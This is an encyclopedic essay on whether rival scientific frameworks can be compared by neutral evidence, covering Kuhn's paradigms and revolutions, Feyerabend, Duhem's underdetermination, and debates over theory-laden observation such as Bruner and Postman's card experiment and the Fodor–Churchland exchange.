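# Kuhn, Feyerabend and whether rival scientific frameworks can be compared by neutral evidence

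## Whether evidence can be neutral between scientific frameworks

In the philosophy of science, incommensurability is the lack of a common measure between two scientific frameworks. A framework here is any large body of theory, methods and standards within which a group of scientists works. Examples are Ptolemy's astronomy, which puts the earth at the centre of the planetary system, and Copernicus's, which puts the sun there. Defenders of incommensurability think that evidence does not easily settle disagreements between followers of different frameworks, because the two sides may differ over what they observe, what their words mean, or what a good theory should do.

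Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996) was an American physicist who became a historian and philosopher of science. Paul Feyerabend (1924–1994) was an Austrian philosopher who began as a follower of Karl Popper and later worked alongside Kuhn at Berkeley. Both applied the word "incommensurable" to scientific theories in 1962, Kuhn in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, which describes long periods of settled research broken by revolutions, and Feyerabend in the essay "Explanation, Reduction and Empiricism". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, the bacteriologist Ludwik Fleck had used the German word for "incommensurable" earlier, in 1927 to describe the gap between medical and scientific thinking, and in 1935 to describe an old concept of disease and the newer one that replaced it.

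Kuhn and Feyerabend denied that incommensurable theories are compared in the way most philosophers of their day supposed, but neither held that such theories cannot be compared. Many readers still took incommensurability as an attack on the rationality of science, and critics ranked the two men among "the worst enemies of science", a phrase from a 1987 article in *Nature*.

### The picture they attacked

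The logical empiricists were philosophers who wanted to base scientific knowledge on experience and logic. They worked at first mostly in Vienna and Berlin in the 1920s and 1930s, and Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel are among the best known. On the standard version of their view, a theory has two vocabularies. Observational terms such as "red", "warm" or "the pointer stands at 3" get their meaning from experience. Theoretical terms such as "electron" or "entropy" get their meaning indirectly, through rules that connect them with observational terms.

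A neutral observation language would contain only observational terms, and those terms would keep their meanings whichever theory the speaker held. With such a language, comparing two theories is straightforward in principle. One deduces the consequences of each, translates them into the neutral language, and checks which come true. Two physicists who agree about nothing else can still read the same number off the same dial. (The logical empiricists argued among themselves about how firm such readings are. Otto Neurath thought that scientists might have to revise any of them.)

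Some philosophers stopped trying to prove theories true and asked instead how probable the evidence makes them. One version of this approach compares a theory with every other theory that someone might imagine to fit the same data, and another considers every test the theory might conceivably face. Kuhn argued that nobody can list all these theories or tests without a neutral vocabulary, because people imagine them from inside the tradition that trained them.

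Kuhn also doubted that anyone could build a pure observation language. The best attempts started with an existing theory, or with a portion of everyday speech, and removed every term that did not refer to perception or logic. The resulting language still had expectations about how the world behaves built into it, and it stopped working once something violated them. Kuhn called the project hopeless as a way of rescuing the old picture, but he was judging the attempts so far and did not offer a proof that it was impossible. He thought the work was worth pursuing and that someone might yet succeed.

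In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, Popper started from a logical asymmetry. No finite number of sightings can prove that every planet always moves in an ellipse, but one planet that leaves its ellipse contradicts the law. Under his method of falsification, scientists should state a theory so that some possible observation would contradict it, look for that observation, and keep the theory only provisionally while the search fails. Popper held that scientists accept observation statements by agreement, which they can later reopen, and not as pure reports of experience. Still, a refutation in his sense needs a statement that contradicts the theory and that the disputants accept.

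Kuhn objected on historical grounds that no theory has ever solved all the puzzles that faced it at a given time. If every misfit counted as a refutation, scientists ought to reject all theories at all times. If only a severe misfit counts, Popper's followers must say how severe. Popper gave part of an answer by requiring a reproducible effect rather than a stray reading. This requirement excludes laboratory accidents, but it is less help with misfits that scientists can reproduce at will and have nonetheless tolerated for decades.

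Feyerabend granted that Popper's method of falsification works well when two theories contradict each other in a shared vocabulary. But he argued that when the theories give different meanings to the sentences that test them, their predictions cannot formally contradict each other, so the method does not apply.

### Duhem's problem

An older difficulty arises even if both sides agree completely about what they have seen. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science, set it out in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). Scientists almost never deduce a prediction from a theory alone. They add auxiliary assumptions: about the instruments, about the initial conditions, about the absence of interference. Write T for the theory, A₁ to Aₙ for the auxiliary assumptions and O for the predicted observation. The deduction has this form:

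T and A₁ and … and Aₙ, therefore O.

If O turns out false, it follows that at least one item on the left is false. It does not follow that T is.

The search for stellar parallax is an example. If the earth travels round the sun, an astronomer views the stars from opposite ends of its orbit every six months, and a nearby star ought to shift slightly against the more distant ones. Tycho Brahe, the most accurate observer of the sixteenth century, found no such shift and took this as evidence that the earth stands still. But the prediction also depends on the auxiliary assumption that the stars are close enough for a naked-eye instrument to register the shift. Copernicans gave up that assumption and kept the moving earth, which committed them to a universe vastly larger than anyone had supposed. Brahe found this extravagant, and he had some reason to, given what he knew, since stars so remote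 would have to be enormous to look as large as they appeared. The auxiliary assumption was shown to be false in 1838, when Friedrich Bessel measured the parallax of the star 61 Cygni at about a third of an arcsecond, roughly two hundred times smaller than the finest angle Brahe could measure.

Philosophers speak of underdetermination when logic and the available evidence do not fix which theory to accept. A failed prediction may leave open which assumption to drop, as in Duhem's argument, or two incompatible theories may fit all the evidence so far equally well. The usual reply is that scientists can test the auxiliary assumptions separately, as Bessel did with his measurement. But his measurement relied on auxiliary assumptions of its own, about telescopes for instance, and it came almost three centuries after Copernicus published. In the meantime, astronomers had to choose on other grounds.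 Duhem thought that the good sense of physicists eventually settles such matters when logic cannot.

Underdetermination and incommensurability are easily confused. Brahe and the Copernicans agreed that no star had visibly shifted, and they could state that result in words both sides understood. The evidence was neutral but did not decide between them, which is underdetermination. Kuhn and Feyerabend raised the further possibility that rivals may not even agree on what the evidence is. Duhem had partly anticipated this. He held that a physicist who reports an experimental result is interpreting what happened in the light of theories he already accepts, so a reader from another school or century may misunderstand the report. He also remarked that both parties to a dispute often claim to have the facts on their side.

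### The side and the diagonal of a square

The word "incommensurable" comes from Greek geometry, where it has an exact meaning. Two lengths are commensurable if some unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into each. The side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable because they have no such unit.

Norton gives the short proof in *Paradoxes of Impossibility*. Suppose a common unit existed and fitted p times into the diagonal and q times into the side. After cancelling any common factors, p and q are not both even. By Pythagoras' theorem, the square on the diagonal is twice the square on the side, so p² = 2q². Then p² is even, so p is even, since an odd number has an odd square. Substituting p = 2a gives 4a² = 2q², or q² = 2a², so q is even by the same reasoning. This contradicts the fact that p and q are not both even, so no such unit exists, and the ratio of diagonal to side,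 √2, is not a ratio of whole numbers.

The side and diagonal of a square can still be compared. The diagonal is about 1.414 times as long as the side. A side of 10 units and a diagonal of 14 nearly satisfy the Pythagorean theorem (the square on the diagonal should be 200 and is 196), and 100 and 141 come proportionally closer (20,000 against 19,881). Larger whole numbers can make the approximation as accurate as one likes, but no unit fits a whole number of times into both lines.

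Kindi (1994), in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, Irrationality*, argued from Greek texts that "incommensurable" never meant "incomparable". A passage in Plato's *Parmenides* treats incommensurable things as greater or less than one another. Euclid's test for incommensurability begins by subtracting the shorter of two lengths from the longer, so whoever runs it must already know which is longer. The remainder is then subtracted from the shorter length, and so on; if no remainder ever divides the one before it exactly, the two lengths are incommensurable. For a square with side 1, subtracting the side from the diagonal (1.414…) leaves 0.414…. That goes into the side twice and leaves 0.171…, which goes into 0.414… twice and leaves 0.071…, and so on without end.

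Kindi also suggested why "incommensurable" sounds like an accusation of irrationality. The Greeks also called incommensurable lengths *alogos*, which meant "without a ratio" in mathematics but could mean "without reason" elsewhere. The English word "irrational" has the same two meanings.

Incommensurable lengths are easy to rank because one can lay one line along another, but theories have no equally obvious method of comparison, and nothing in geometry guarantees that they have one at all. Kuhn still thought that scientists can compare theories by their fit with the facts. He thought it made little sense to ask whether a single theory agrees with the facts, since every historically important theory has more or less agreed with them, but good sense to ask which of two actual rivals agrees better. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he counted the Ptolemaic and Copernican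 theories as incommensurable, yet anyone can compare their predictions of planetary positions and see which are more accurate.

Feyerabend thought that incommensurable theories could be compared by experiment but not by logic. In a logical comparison, a sentence deduced from one theory confirms or contradicts a sentence deduced from the other. His position is easy to misread because he wrote in 1962 that incommensurable theories "may not possess any comparable consequences, observational or otherwise", and some philosophers took this literally. Shapere (1998), in *Incommensurability*, attributed to both Kuhn and Feyerabend the view that Newton's and Einstein's concepts of mass are "too radically different to be compared at all". Sankey (2006), in *Incommensurability*, was more careful and defined the relation as "incomparability, or limited comparability". In the 1962 essay, Feyerabend described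 an experiment that he thought had decided between two incommensurable theories of heat, and he recommended inventing incommensurable rivals because they make established theories easier to test.

### Observations, meanings and standards

Evidence is neutral between two frameworks if people on both sides can describe, accept and weigh it without first adopting either framework. The logical empiricists wanted more than this, a language that would serve for every possible theory, but two scientists in a dispute need only enough common ground for their own case. Kuhn's doubts about a universal observation language therefore do not show that a particular pair of rivals lacks neutral evidence. He conceded this when he wrote that the changes in a revolution are never total, and that scientists afterwards keep most of their instruments and much of their language.

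For a given dispute, one has to ask separately whether the rival frameworks share observations, meanings and standards. Kuhn thought they could differ in all three at once. Feyerabend at first wrote only about differences in meaning.

The question about observations is whether training in a framework changes what scientists see or only what they conclude from it. Kuhn held that where Galileo saw a pendulum, a follower of Aristotle would have seen a heavy body falling with difficulty toward its resting place. If that is literally true, the two have no common starting point in perception, but they do have one if they saw the same swinging stone and explained it differently.

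Two groups of astronomers can look at the same lights in the sky and still mean different things by the same word. Ptolemaic astronomers counted the sun as a planet and did not count the earth; Copernicans did the reverse. Ptolemaic astronomers therefore could not simply check the sentence "planets go round the sun" and find it false, because for them the sun was one of the planets.

Differing standards raise a separate difficulty. People can agree on the observations and understand one another, yet still disagree about how well the evidence supports a theory. Newton gave laws for the attraction between bodies without giving its cause. Kuhn reports that many of Newton's contemporaries rejected the theory for that reason, since the physics of Aristotle and of Descartes had taught them to expect a cause. A follower of Descartes could have accepted every planetary position Newton calculated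 and still denied that he had explained why the planets move as they do.

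## Paradigms, normal science and revolutions

Kuhn's doubts about neutral evidence grew out of his reading of history. He held that a mature science alternates between long periods in which scientists agree on fundamentals and shorter ones in which they replace those fundamentals. During the long periods, they also agree on what a good solution looks like, so evidence usually settles their disputes. When two frameworks compete, scientists can still compare them, but they have no shared model of good work for judging both.

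### Before the first paradigm

Kuhn illustrated the stage before a paradigm with the study of electricity in the early eighteenth century, since he dated the first firm paradigm in astronomy to prehistory. There were then almost as many theories of electricity as important experimenters. Some took attraction as basic, treated repulsion as a mechanical rebound and put off the study of conduction. Others started from conduction, thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through bodies, and had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion. Most of these men read one another's work, but they had no common foundations and no standard set of experiments that everyone had to explain.

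Without a shared theory, all facts look about equally relevant, and people mostly collect the ones that are easiest to find. Seventeenth-century surveys of heat mention the warmth of dung heaps, which was too complex to explain at the time. Early surveys of electricity almost never mention that chaff drawn to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again, because the bounce looked like a mechanical effect. Rival schools also had no agreed standard of failure, so a result that counted against one could be a side issue for another that had never set out to explain it.

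Kuhn regarded these experimenters as scientists and credited them with real discoveries. He also admitted in his preface that he had distinguished too sharply between the pre-paradigm period and what follows it, since each early school works from something much like a paradigm. Researchers in a pre-paradigm field do have frameworks, but they don't all accept the same one.

### The achievement that creates a paradigm

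The rival schools fade when one of them produces a result impressive enough to attract most of the next generation. In the 1740s several experimenters who believed in an electrical fluid tried to bottle it. They held a glass vial of water in one hand, charged the water from an electrostatic generator, touched it with the other hand and got a severe shock. Benjamin Franklin explained the resulting device, the Leyden jar. Kuhn thought this explanation was the most effective argument for Franklin's theory of electricity, which became the paradigm even though it never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Within a few decades electricians took the foundations of their subject for granted and increasingly wrote articles for one another instead of books for the educated public. Jean-Antoine Nollet, once the most influential electrician on the Continent, held out against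 the theory, and Franklin said he lived to see himself almost the last of his sect.

Kuhn defined paradigms as "universally recognized scientific achievements" from which a community takes, for some period, its models of what to work on and what counts as a solution. Such an achievement must be unprecedented enough to win a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems to solve.

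Ptolemy's *Almagest*, written in the second century AD, met both conditions. Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars, but about every two years it slows, stops, moves westward for some ten weeks and then resumes its course. Ptolemy explained this by placing the planet on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels round a larger circle. When Mars swings through the part of the epicycle nearest the earth, the small circle carries it backward faster than the large one carries it forward. With suitable sizes and speeds for the circles, an astronomer could calculate any planet's position on any date. No other ancient system did this so well, and small errors remained for Ptolemy's successors to work on.

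### Exemplars and the disciplinary matrix

Kuhn took the word "paradigm" from grammar, where "amo, amas, amat" shows how to conjugate many other Latin verbs. Kindi, in *Paradigm*, notes that Georg Lichtenberg, an eighteenth-century German physicist, had already compared exemplary scientific achievements to grammatical examples. Scientists use a paradigm more as judges use a precedent, working out what it implies for new and harder cases, whereas a pupil only repeats the pattern with another verb.

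The book also used "paradigm" far more loosely. James Conant, who had introduced Kuhn to the history of science while president of Harvard, warned him in June 1961 that readers might dismiss him for using the word as a "magic verbal wand", according to a letter cited in Kindi's *Kuhn's Paradigms*. Margaret Masterman, in *The Nature of a Paradigm* (1970), distinguished some twenty-one senses of the word, from a concrete achievement to a myth or a whole way of seeing. She was a sympathetic critic who found originality in Kuhn's idea that a paradigm can work before there is a theory. She concluded that a paradigm must be an artefact scientists use to solve puzzles, not a metaphysical world-view.

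Partly in response to Margaret Masterman, Kuhn separated two meanings of "paradigm" in a postscript he wrote in 1969. An exemplar is a concrete solved problem from which scientists learn how to pose and solve others. The disciplinary matrix is everything that members of a research community share. Kuhn listed four parts of it: symbolic generalizations, models, values and exemplars. Symbolic generalizations are formulas that members use without argument, such as Newton's f = ma. Models range from helpful analogies, such as picturing gas molecules as billiard balls, to beliefs about what the world contains. Values are qualities that members want in a theory, such as accurate prediction. A Ptolemaic astronomer's matrix would include the principle that heavenly motions are combinations of circular ones, a picture of the earth at rest, a demand that tables match the observed positions, and Ptolemy's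 worked calculations for particular planets.

Kuhn called exemplars the most novel and least understood part of his book. Every physics student learns f = ma, but knowing the formula is not enough to write down the right equation for a given problem. For a falling body it becomes mg = m d²s/dt². For a pendulum of length l it becomes mg sin θ = −ml d²θ/dt². Students often understand a chapter but still cannot do the exercises at the end. They get past this by learning to see a new problem as like one they have already solved.

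The postscript traces the same process in research. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to the same height on another, and he recognised a pendulum as a similar case. Christiaan Huygens then treated a solid swinging body as many of Galileo's pendulums joined together. Daniel Bernoulli worked out the speed of water flowing out of a hole in a tank by treating the flow as if it were Huygens's pendulum. All three relied on the principle that a system's centre of gravity can rise only as far as it has fallen, but nobody could tell from the principle alone how to apply it to a tank.

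Scientists who know the same theory may apply its terms differently if they trained on different problems. Kuhn described an investigator who asked a chemist and a physicist whether a single atom of helium is a molecule. The chemist said it is, because it behaves like one in the kinetic theory of gases, while the physicist said it is not, because it has no molecular spectrum.

Critics charged that scientists who do not follow rules are not being rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* answers that people also recognise a resemblance between family members without applying rules, and nobody calls that irrational. This reply works for judgements that trained people share. But when two communities have learned from different exemplars and see different resemblances, neither can appeal to a rule to show the other its mistake.

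### Normal science

Most scientists spend their careers on what Kuhn called mopping up. They measure more precisely the facts that are important to their paradigm, bring predictions and observations closer together, and work out how the theory applies where it is still ambiguous. Kuhn called this normal science and compared it to solving puzzles.

A puzzle in Kuhn's sense has an assured solution and rules for reaching it. Finding a cure for cancer may not be a puzzle, because there may be no cure. In a jigsaw puzzle, the player must use every piece, plain side down, and interlock them without force. A child who scatters the pieces to make a prettier picture has not solved it. By the same reasoning, a Ptolemaic astronomer who assumed that the earth moves would have changed the puzzle instead of solving it.

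Failure at this stage counts against the scientist. If an astronomer's adjusted circles still give the wrong position for Mars, his colleagues conclude that he has not found the right adjustment. Kuhn quoted the proverb about the poor carpenter who blames his tools.

### Anomaly and crisis

An anomaly is a result that contradicts what the accepted paradigm leads scientists to expect and that they struggle to explain. Scientists often tolerate anomalies for a long time. Kuhn could give no general rule for when an anomaly becomes serious, but he thought several circumstances usually combine to make it so. The anomaly may contradict a basic principle of the paradigm, it may block a practical application, or the best scientists in the field may have failed to resolve it for too long.

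He found the last two in astronomy. Ptolemy's successors could always remove an error by adjusting the circles, but the system's complexity grew much faster than its accuracy, and correcting one error tended to produce another elsewhere. Meanwhile the calendar had slipped by about ten days against the seasons, and the pressure to reform it made one of the old discrepancies urgent. In the preface to his 1543 book, Copernicus compared the astronomers of his time to an artist who takes hands, feet and head from different models and ends up with a monster.

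In a crisis, scientists start to count failures against the paradigm itself. They produce many competing versions of it, disagree about which is the real one, argue about philosophy and try experiments just to see what happens. Few admit to a crisis as openly as the physicist Wolfgang Pauli, who wrote to a friend shortly before the new quantum mechanics of 1925 that he wished he had been a movie comedian and had never heard of physics. A crisis has three possible outcomes: ordinary methods solve the problem after all, scientists set it aside for a later generation, or someone proposes a new paradigm.

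Historians have since questioned whether Ptolemaic astronomy was in crisis. Owen Gingerich recalculated sixteenth-century planetary tables in the 1970s and found that their makers had used Ptolemy's scheme much as he left it, without piling up extra circles. Later tables based on Copernicus's theory had errors of about the same size. Gingerich concluded that Copernicus was seeking a more harmonious arrangement, not responding to failed predictions. Copernicus's comparison of the older astronomy to a monster, in his preface, fits either reading. But Kuhn had named technical breakdown as the core of this crisis, so if Gingerich is right, Kuhn's most famous example does not support that part of the cycle.

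### Revolution and the new normal science

Kuhn defines a scientific revolution as an episode in which a community replaces an older paradigm, wholly or in part, with an incompatible new one. Copernicus, for example, explained the backward motion of Mars as an appearance created when the earth overtakes it on an inner track. The earth goes round the sun in about 365 days and Mars in about 687, so each day the earth gains 1/365 − 1/687 of a circuit on Mars. It therefore catches up about every 780 days, which is the observed interval. Copernicus's arrangement also implies that Mars appears to move backward only when it stands opposite the sun. Ptolemy had to assume this separately, and he had to choose the speed of the epicycle to fit the 780-day interval.

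But Copernicus also kept circular motion, and he needed many small circles of his own to match the observations. Kuhn judged the finished system neither simpler nor more accurate than Ptolemy's, and he thought no observation then available could decide between them. Kuhn also pointed out that Aristarchus had put the sun at the centre in the third century BC. Greek astronomers ignored the proposal, which Kuhn thought reasonable because a moving earth would not have solved any problem they had at the time.

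Kuhn held that a failed prediction is never enough to overthrow a paradigm. Scientists declare a paradigm invalid only when they have another to replace it, and they decide by comparing both paradigms with nature and with each other. In his view, someone who rejects a paradigm without accepting a new one has stopped doing science. Kuhn meant this as a historical claim, but he partly turned it into a definition, and he acknowledged that it would come to look like a tautology to anyone who accepted his account. A historian who found a community that had abandoned its paradigm without replacing it could hardly use the case as a counterexample, since Kuhn would say that its members were no longer scientists.

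The revolution that Copernicus began took more than a century. Johannes Kepler replaced Copernicus's circles with ellipses in 1609, and Newton derived Kepler's laws from his own laws of motion and gravitation in the *Principia* of 1687. To do so, he had to neglect the pull of the planets on one another. Leonhard Euler, Joseph-Louis Lagrange and Pierre-Simon Laplace did some of their best work on these forces in the eighteenth century. Their work was normal science again, now judged by its agreement with Newton's laws.

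### Kuhn loss

The Cartesians, the followers of Descartes, faulted Newton's theory for lacking a mechanism for attraction. Earlier theories had given a mechanism for the motion of the planets. In Ptolemaic astronomy, solid crystalline spheres in contact with one another carried the planets round, and in Descartes's physics whirlpools of fine matter did so. Once physicists had accepted Newton's theory, they stopped regarding the missing mechanism as a defect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when Charles-Augustin de Coulomb proposed a law of electrical attraction that also lacked a mechanism, its similarity to Newton's law counted in its favour.

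Philosophers use the term "Kuhn loss" for cases where the old paradigm solved a problem, or counted it as important, and the new one leaves it unsolved or dismisses it. If science simply accumulated, scientists after a revolution would regard as solved every problem they had regarded as solved before, and some more. Kuhn loss means that they no longer regard at least one of those earlier problems as solved, however many others they now do.

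A defender of accumulation can reply that the whirlpools never existed, so physicists lost only a false explanation. This is a good reply about the explanation, but physicists had also dropped a real question. By the later eighteenth century they had mostly stopped asking how gravity works, and in 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity gave a new answer, the curvature of space and time.

Kuhn still believed in progress. He thought that a new paradigm must solve some of the outstanding anomalies and keep nearly all of the old one's power to solve quantitative problems, so the losses are mostly in qualitative explanation. On balance, scientists can solve more puzzles after a revolution than before. But judging whether the new paradigm is better requires deciding how much each problem matters, and Kuhn thought there were no rules for this. A Cartesian who cared more about the cause of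 gravity than about the exact position of the moon could agree with a Newtonian about which problems each paradigm solved and still think that physics had got worse.

### Why commitment might make science productive

Kuhn defends scientists for not questioning their theories. He argues that researchers need a shared paradigm to tell which facts deserve years of work. Before Coulomb, people who measured electrical forces with ordinary pan balances found no simple regularity. Coulomb already believed that each particle of electrical fluid acts on every other at a distance, so he built an apparatus to measure the force between point charges, and he found his law.

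Agreement also saves time. When Robert Symmer proposed in 1759 that there are two electrical fluids rather than one, electricians stayed divided for years, but they soon decided that no experiment could distinguish the two versions and went on with their work.

Commitment to a paradigm also keeps scientists working on hard problems long enough to solve them. For about sixty years, calculations from Newton's theory gave only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point in its orbit closest to the earth. A few people proposed changing the law of gravitation, but most mathematicians kept working with it. In 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the error was in the mathematics and that Newton's law did not need to change.

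Kuhn ends his argument by explaining how normal science leads to its own overthrow. Only someone who knows exactly what to expect can notice that something has gone wrong, so scientists who work out a paradigm in fine detail will find its real faults sooner than people who explore at random. Because they are reluctant to give the paradigm up, they do not waste effort on false alarms.

The case of the moon supports Kuhn, but only because we know that Newton's theory turned out to be right about it. Astronomers were just as patient with a small discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury, which Newton's theory could not explain and general relativity does. Nobody in the eighteenth or nineteenth century could have used Kuhn's argument to tell which of the two anomalies deserved patience.

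### The London dispute of 1965

Philosophers argued over normal science at a colloquium at Bedford College, London, in 1965. The organisers had planned a debate between Kuhn and Feyerabend, but Feyerabend fell ill and John Watkins, a follower of Popper, took his place. Popper chaired the session. The papers appeared in 1970 in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*.

Kuhn argued in "Logic of Discovery or Psychology of Research?" that puzzle-solving separates science from other pursuits better than Popper's testing does. Astrologers made predictions that could fail and often did. They blamed the failures on uncertain birth times or the great number of influences, and these excuses were not foolish, since doctors and weather forecasters said similar things. But an astrologer could do nothing further with a failed prediction, whereas an astronomer who mispredicted the position of Mars could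 check the observation or adjust an epicycle. Feyerabend objected in 1970 that safe-breakers also have a tradition of solving puzzles. The objection shows that puzzle-solving is not enough to make a pursuit scientific, but it does not undermine the contrast between astronomers and astrologers.

Popper accepted that normal science exists and said that Kuhn had made him see it more clearly, but he thought it dangerous. He pitied the normal scientist as a victim of bad teaching who had learned techniques without asking why they work. He also doubted that one paradigm usually dominates a field. He wrote that Kuhn's scheme fitted astronomy fairly well, but that in the theory of matter, atomic theories had competed fruitfully with theories of continuous matter since antiquity.

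Popper conceded, however, that scientists need some dogmatism, because those who give in to criticism too easily never find out how strong their theories are. Kuhn replied that scientists must live with a framework and explore it before they can break it. By this point they disagreed less about whether scientists should defend a theory under attack than about whether they should defend it knowing the alternatives or because their training had never seriously presented any.

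Watkins compared Kuhn's scientific community to a closed society and thought it could never produce a new paradigm. Kuhn had written that a new paradigm, or a sufficient hint of one, sometimes emerges all at once in the middle of the night. Watkins answered that a theory large enough to replace an old one takes years to develop, so its inventor must have been thinking outside the old paradigm well before the revolution. The case of Copernicus supports him, since Copernicus circulated a sketch of his system about thirty years before he published it. But Kuhn needs only the weaker claim that most of a community works within one paradigm most of the time, and a single exception like Copernicus does not refute that.

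Stephen Toulmin, a British philosopher, attacked Kuhn's contrast between normal and revolutionary science. He compared it to geology, where some had once explained the earth's history by a few great catastrophes. As geologists studied the record more closely, the catastrophes became smaller and more numerous until they looked like ordinary change. Toulmin expected the same to happen to Kuhn's revolutions, because scientists modify their concepts all the time. Kuhn had already conceded much of this by allowing for revolutions that affect only one specialty. For example, X-rays upset physicists who worked on radiation, but astronomers could accept them as a simple addition to knowledge.

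Kuhn replied that one must ask for whom a change is revolutionary. A revolution requires some community to give up commitments it already holds, and he wrote in the 1969 postscript that the community might have fewer than twenty-five members. This preserves the distinction between adding to a body of belief and rebuilding it. But if groups that small can have revolutions, a large science may have one under way somewhere nearly all the time, and the long calm between revolutions exists only within individual specialties.

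## Whether observation depends on theory

Scientists who learn from different exemplars come to see different resemblances between problems. Kuhn thought their training also affects what they observe, which suggests an argument against neutral evidence:

1. Training in a paradigm shapes what scientists perceive or report.
2. Followers of rival paradigms have had different training.
3. So followers of rival paradigms perceive or report different things when they face the same situation.
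4. So no observation is neutral between rival paradigms.

Philosophers call an observation theory-laden when its content or description depends on the theory the observer holds. The American philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson made the idea famous in 1958 by imagining Tycho Brahe and Kepler watching the dawn together. Brahe, who thinks the earth stands still, sees the sun climb above the horizon, while Kepler sees the horizon drop away beneath a stationary sun.

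The argument's last step is weak. It holds only if training affects every observation that bears on the dispute, in a way that neither side can correct. But Brahe and Kepler could both have recorded the minute when the edge of the sun appeared.

The first premise also treats three claims as one. A theory may change how things look to a scientist, how he describes what he sees, or which observations he makes and trusts. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

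### The playing-card experiment

Kuhn relied on Bruner and Postman's *On the Perception of Incongruity* (1949) for evidence about perception. The two psychologists showed 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe five playing cards each. Between one and four of the five cards had the wrong colour for their suit, such as a black four of hearts or a red six of spades. Each card appeared three times for 10 milliseconds, then three times for 30, and so on up to a full second. Students said what they had seen after each exposure, and two correct answers in a row counted as recognition.

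Students needed 28 milliseconds on average to recognise normal cards and 114 to recognise trick cards. They had recognised every normal card by 350 milliseconds, but after a second they had still not recognised about one trick card in ten. All but one student at some point mistook a trick card for a normal one, for instance by calling a red six of spades the six of hearts. One student called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times. Half the students described red spades and clubs as an in-between colour, such as purple or brown. Sixteen students became confused at some point, and one was no longer sure what a spade looked like.

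Students quickly got better at recognizing trick cards once they knew such cards existed. Those shown a trick card before any other card needed 360 milliseconds to recognize it, while those who had already seen two or three trick cards needed 84. Practice with normal cards did not help, so skill with the device was probably not the main reason for the improvement, although Bruner and Postman's design could not completely separate the effect of that skill from the effect of knowing about trick cards.

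The experiment is good evidence that people are slow to recognise what they do not expect, at least in very short flashes. It is less clear whether the trick cards looked normal to the students. They may have caught a glimpse and reported the most likely card, and the psychologists had only their reports. The reports of purple spades are the best evidence that expectation changed how the cards looked, since nobody who knows playing cards would guess purple. Imperfect paint does not explain these reports, because the normal red cards had the same paint and only 15 per cent of students reported odd colours for them.

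Most of the students also corrected themselves after a longer look, and any of them could have checked by picking up the card. Kuhn admitted that such experiments only suggest, and do not prove, that careful scientific observation works the same way. He used this one mainly as a model of how scientists come to notice anomalies. Horner and Tung repeated the experiment in 2011. FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in a register of replications, lists the outcome as mixed and quotes their conclusion that the findings do not fit the idea that people resist incongruities.

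### Gestalt switches and "different worlds"

Kuhn compared a change of paradigm to a Gestalt switch, as when someone who sees a drawing as a duck suddenly sees it as a rabbit. One of his examples was the discovery of Uranus. On at least seventeen occasions between 1690 and 1781, astronomers recorded a star where Uranus must have been. In 1781 William Herschel, using a better telescope, saw that the object had a disc and announced that he had found a comet. Astronomers tried for months to fit a comet's orbit to it before Anders Lexell suggested that it was a planet. Kuhn thought this change of view helped astronomers notice the asteroids, the first of which Giuseppe Piazzi found in 1801.

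A sceptic can reply that the earlier astronomers saw the same speck of light but misclassified it. The positions they recorded for their "star" were still good data, and later astronomers used them to calculate the planet's orbit.

Kuhn himself pointed out that scientists do not report the kind of switch people experience with the duck-rabbit. Someone looking at the drawing can switch back and forth and check that the lines on the paper stay the same. A convert to Copernicus, by contrast, says that he once mistook the moon for a planet, not that it used to look like a planet and now looks like a satellite. Kuhn therefore had to look for indirect signs of a switch, such as a burst of new discoveries made with old instruments.

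Kuhn wrote that, although the world itself does not change with a paradigm, "the scientist afterward works in a different world". Commentators disagree about what he meant. On a modest reading, a scientist's "world" is what he notices and works on, and it changes as a city does for someone who trains as an architect. On a literal reading, paradigms partly create the things that scientists study. This reading makes it hard to say what rivals disagree about, since each side would be right about its own world. Kuhn's remark that the world itself does not change also counts against it.

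Paul Hoyningen-Huene, a German philosopher, proposed a reading of Kuhn modelled on Kant. On this reading, there is a fixed world that nobody can know directly and a world of appearances that scientists help to shape with their concepts. A revolution changes only the world of appearances. Kuhn later called himself a Kantian with movable categories, which fits this reading well. Ian Hacking, a Canadian philosopher, suggested instead that individual things stay the same while scientists change how they sort them into kinds. On Hacking's reading, two scientists with rival frameworks can still point their telescopes at the same object and compare the positions they measure.

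### Fodor and Churchland

Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher of psychology, argued in "Observation Reconsidered" (1984) that perception is largely insulated from belief. One of his examples was the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length have fins at their ends, pointing inward on one line and outward on the other. The line with outward fins looks longer, even to someone who has just measured both. If believing that the lines are equal cannot make them look equal, then accepting Copernicus's theory is unlikely to change how the dawn looks. Fodor agreed that the visual system makes assumptions, for example about how corners look from a distance. But he held that it cannot draw on everything else a person believes, so scientists with rival theories see much the same things.

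Paul Churchland, a Canadian philosopher, replied in 1988 that years of training might change what people perceive, even if a single belief cannot. People who wear lenses that turn everything upside down learn to get about normally within weeks, and trained musicians hear notes within a chord that other people miss. He added that everybody's visual system has assumptions built into it, and that if these are wrong, observers will agree with one another but all be mistaken.

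Fodor answered that a visual system has to be able to recalibrate itself, if only because children's heads grow, and that adapting to lenses does not show that learning a theory changes how anything looks. He was right that neither of Churchland's examples involves a theory of the kind scientists argue about. Churchland's point about shared assumptions does little to weaken the case for neutral evidence between two particular rivals, because both make those assumptions.

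Psychologists have since reported hundreds of effects of belief, desire or bodily state on perception. In one well-known experiment, people who wore a heavy backpack judged a hill to be steeper. Frank Durgin and colleagues repeated it in 2009 and told some participants that the backpack held equipment for measuring muscle activity. The effect disappeared in that group, which suggests that people in the original experiment had guessed what the experimenters expected of them. Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl reviewed these studies in *Cognition Does Not Affect Perception* (2016) and concluded that none had clearly shown an effect on seeing itself, as opposed to judgement, memory or attention.

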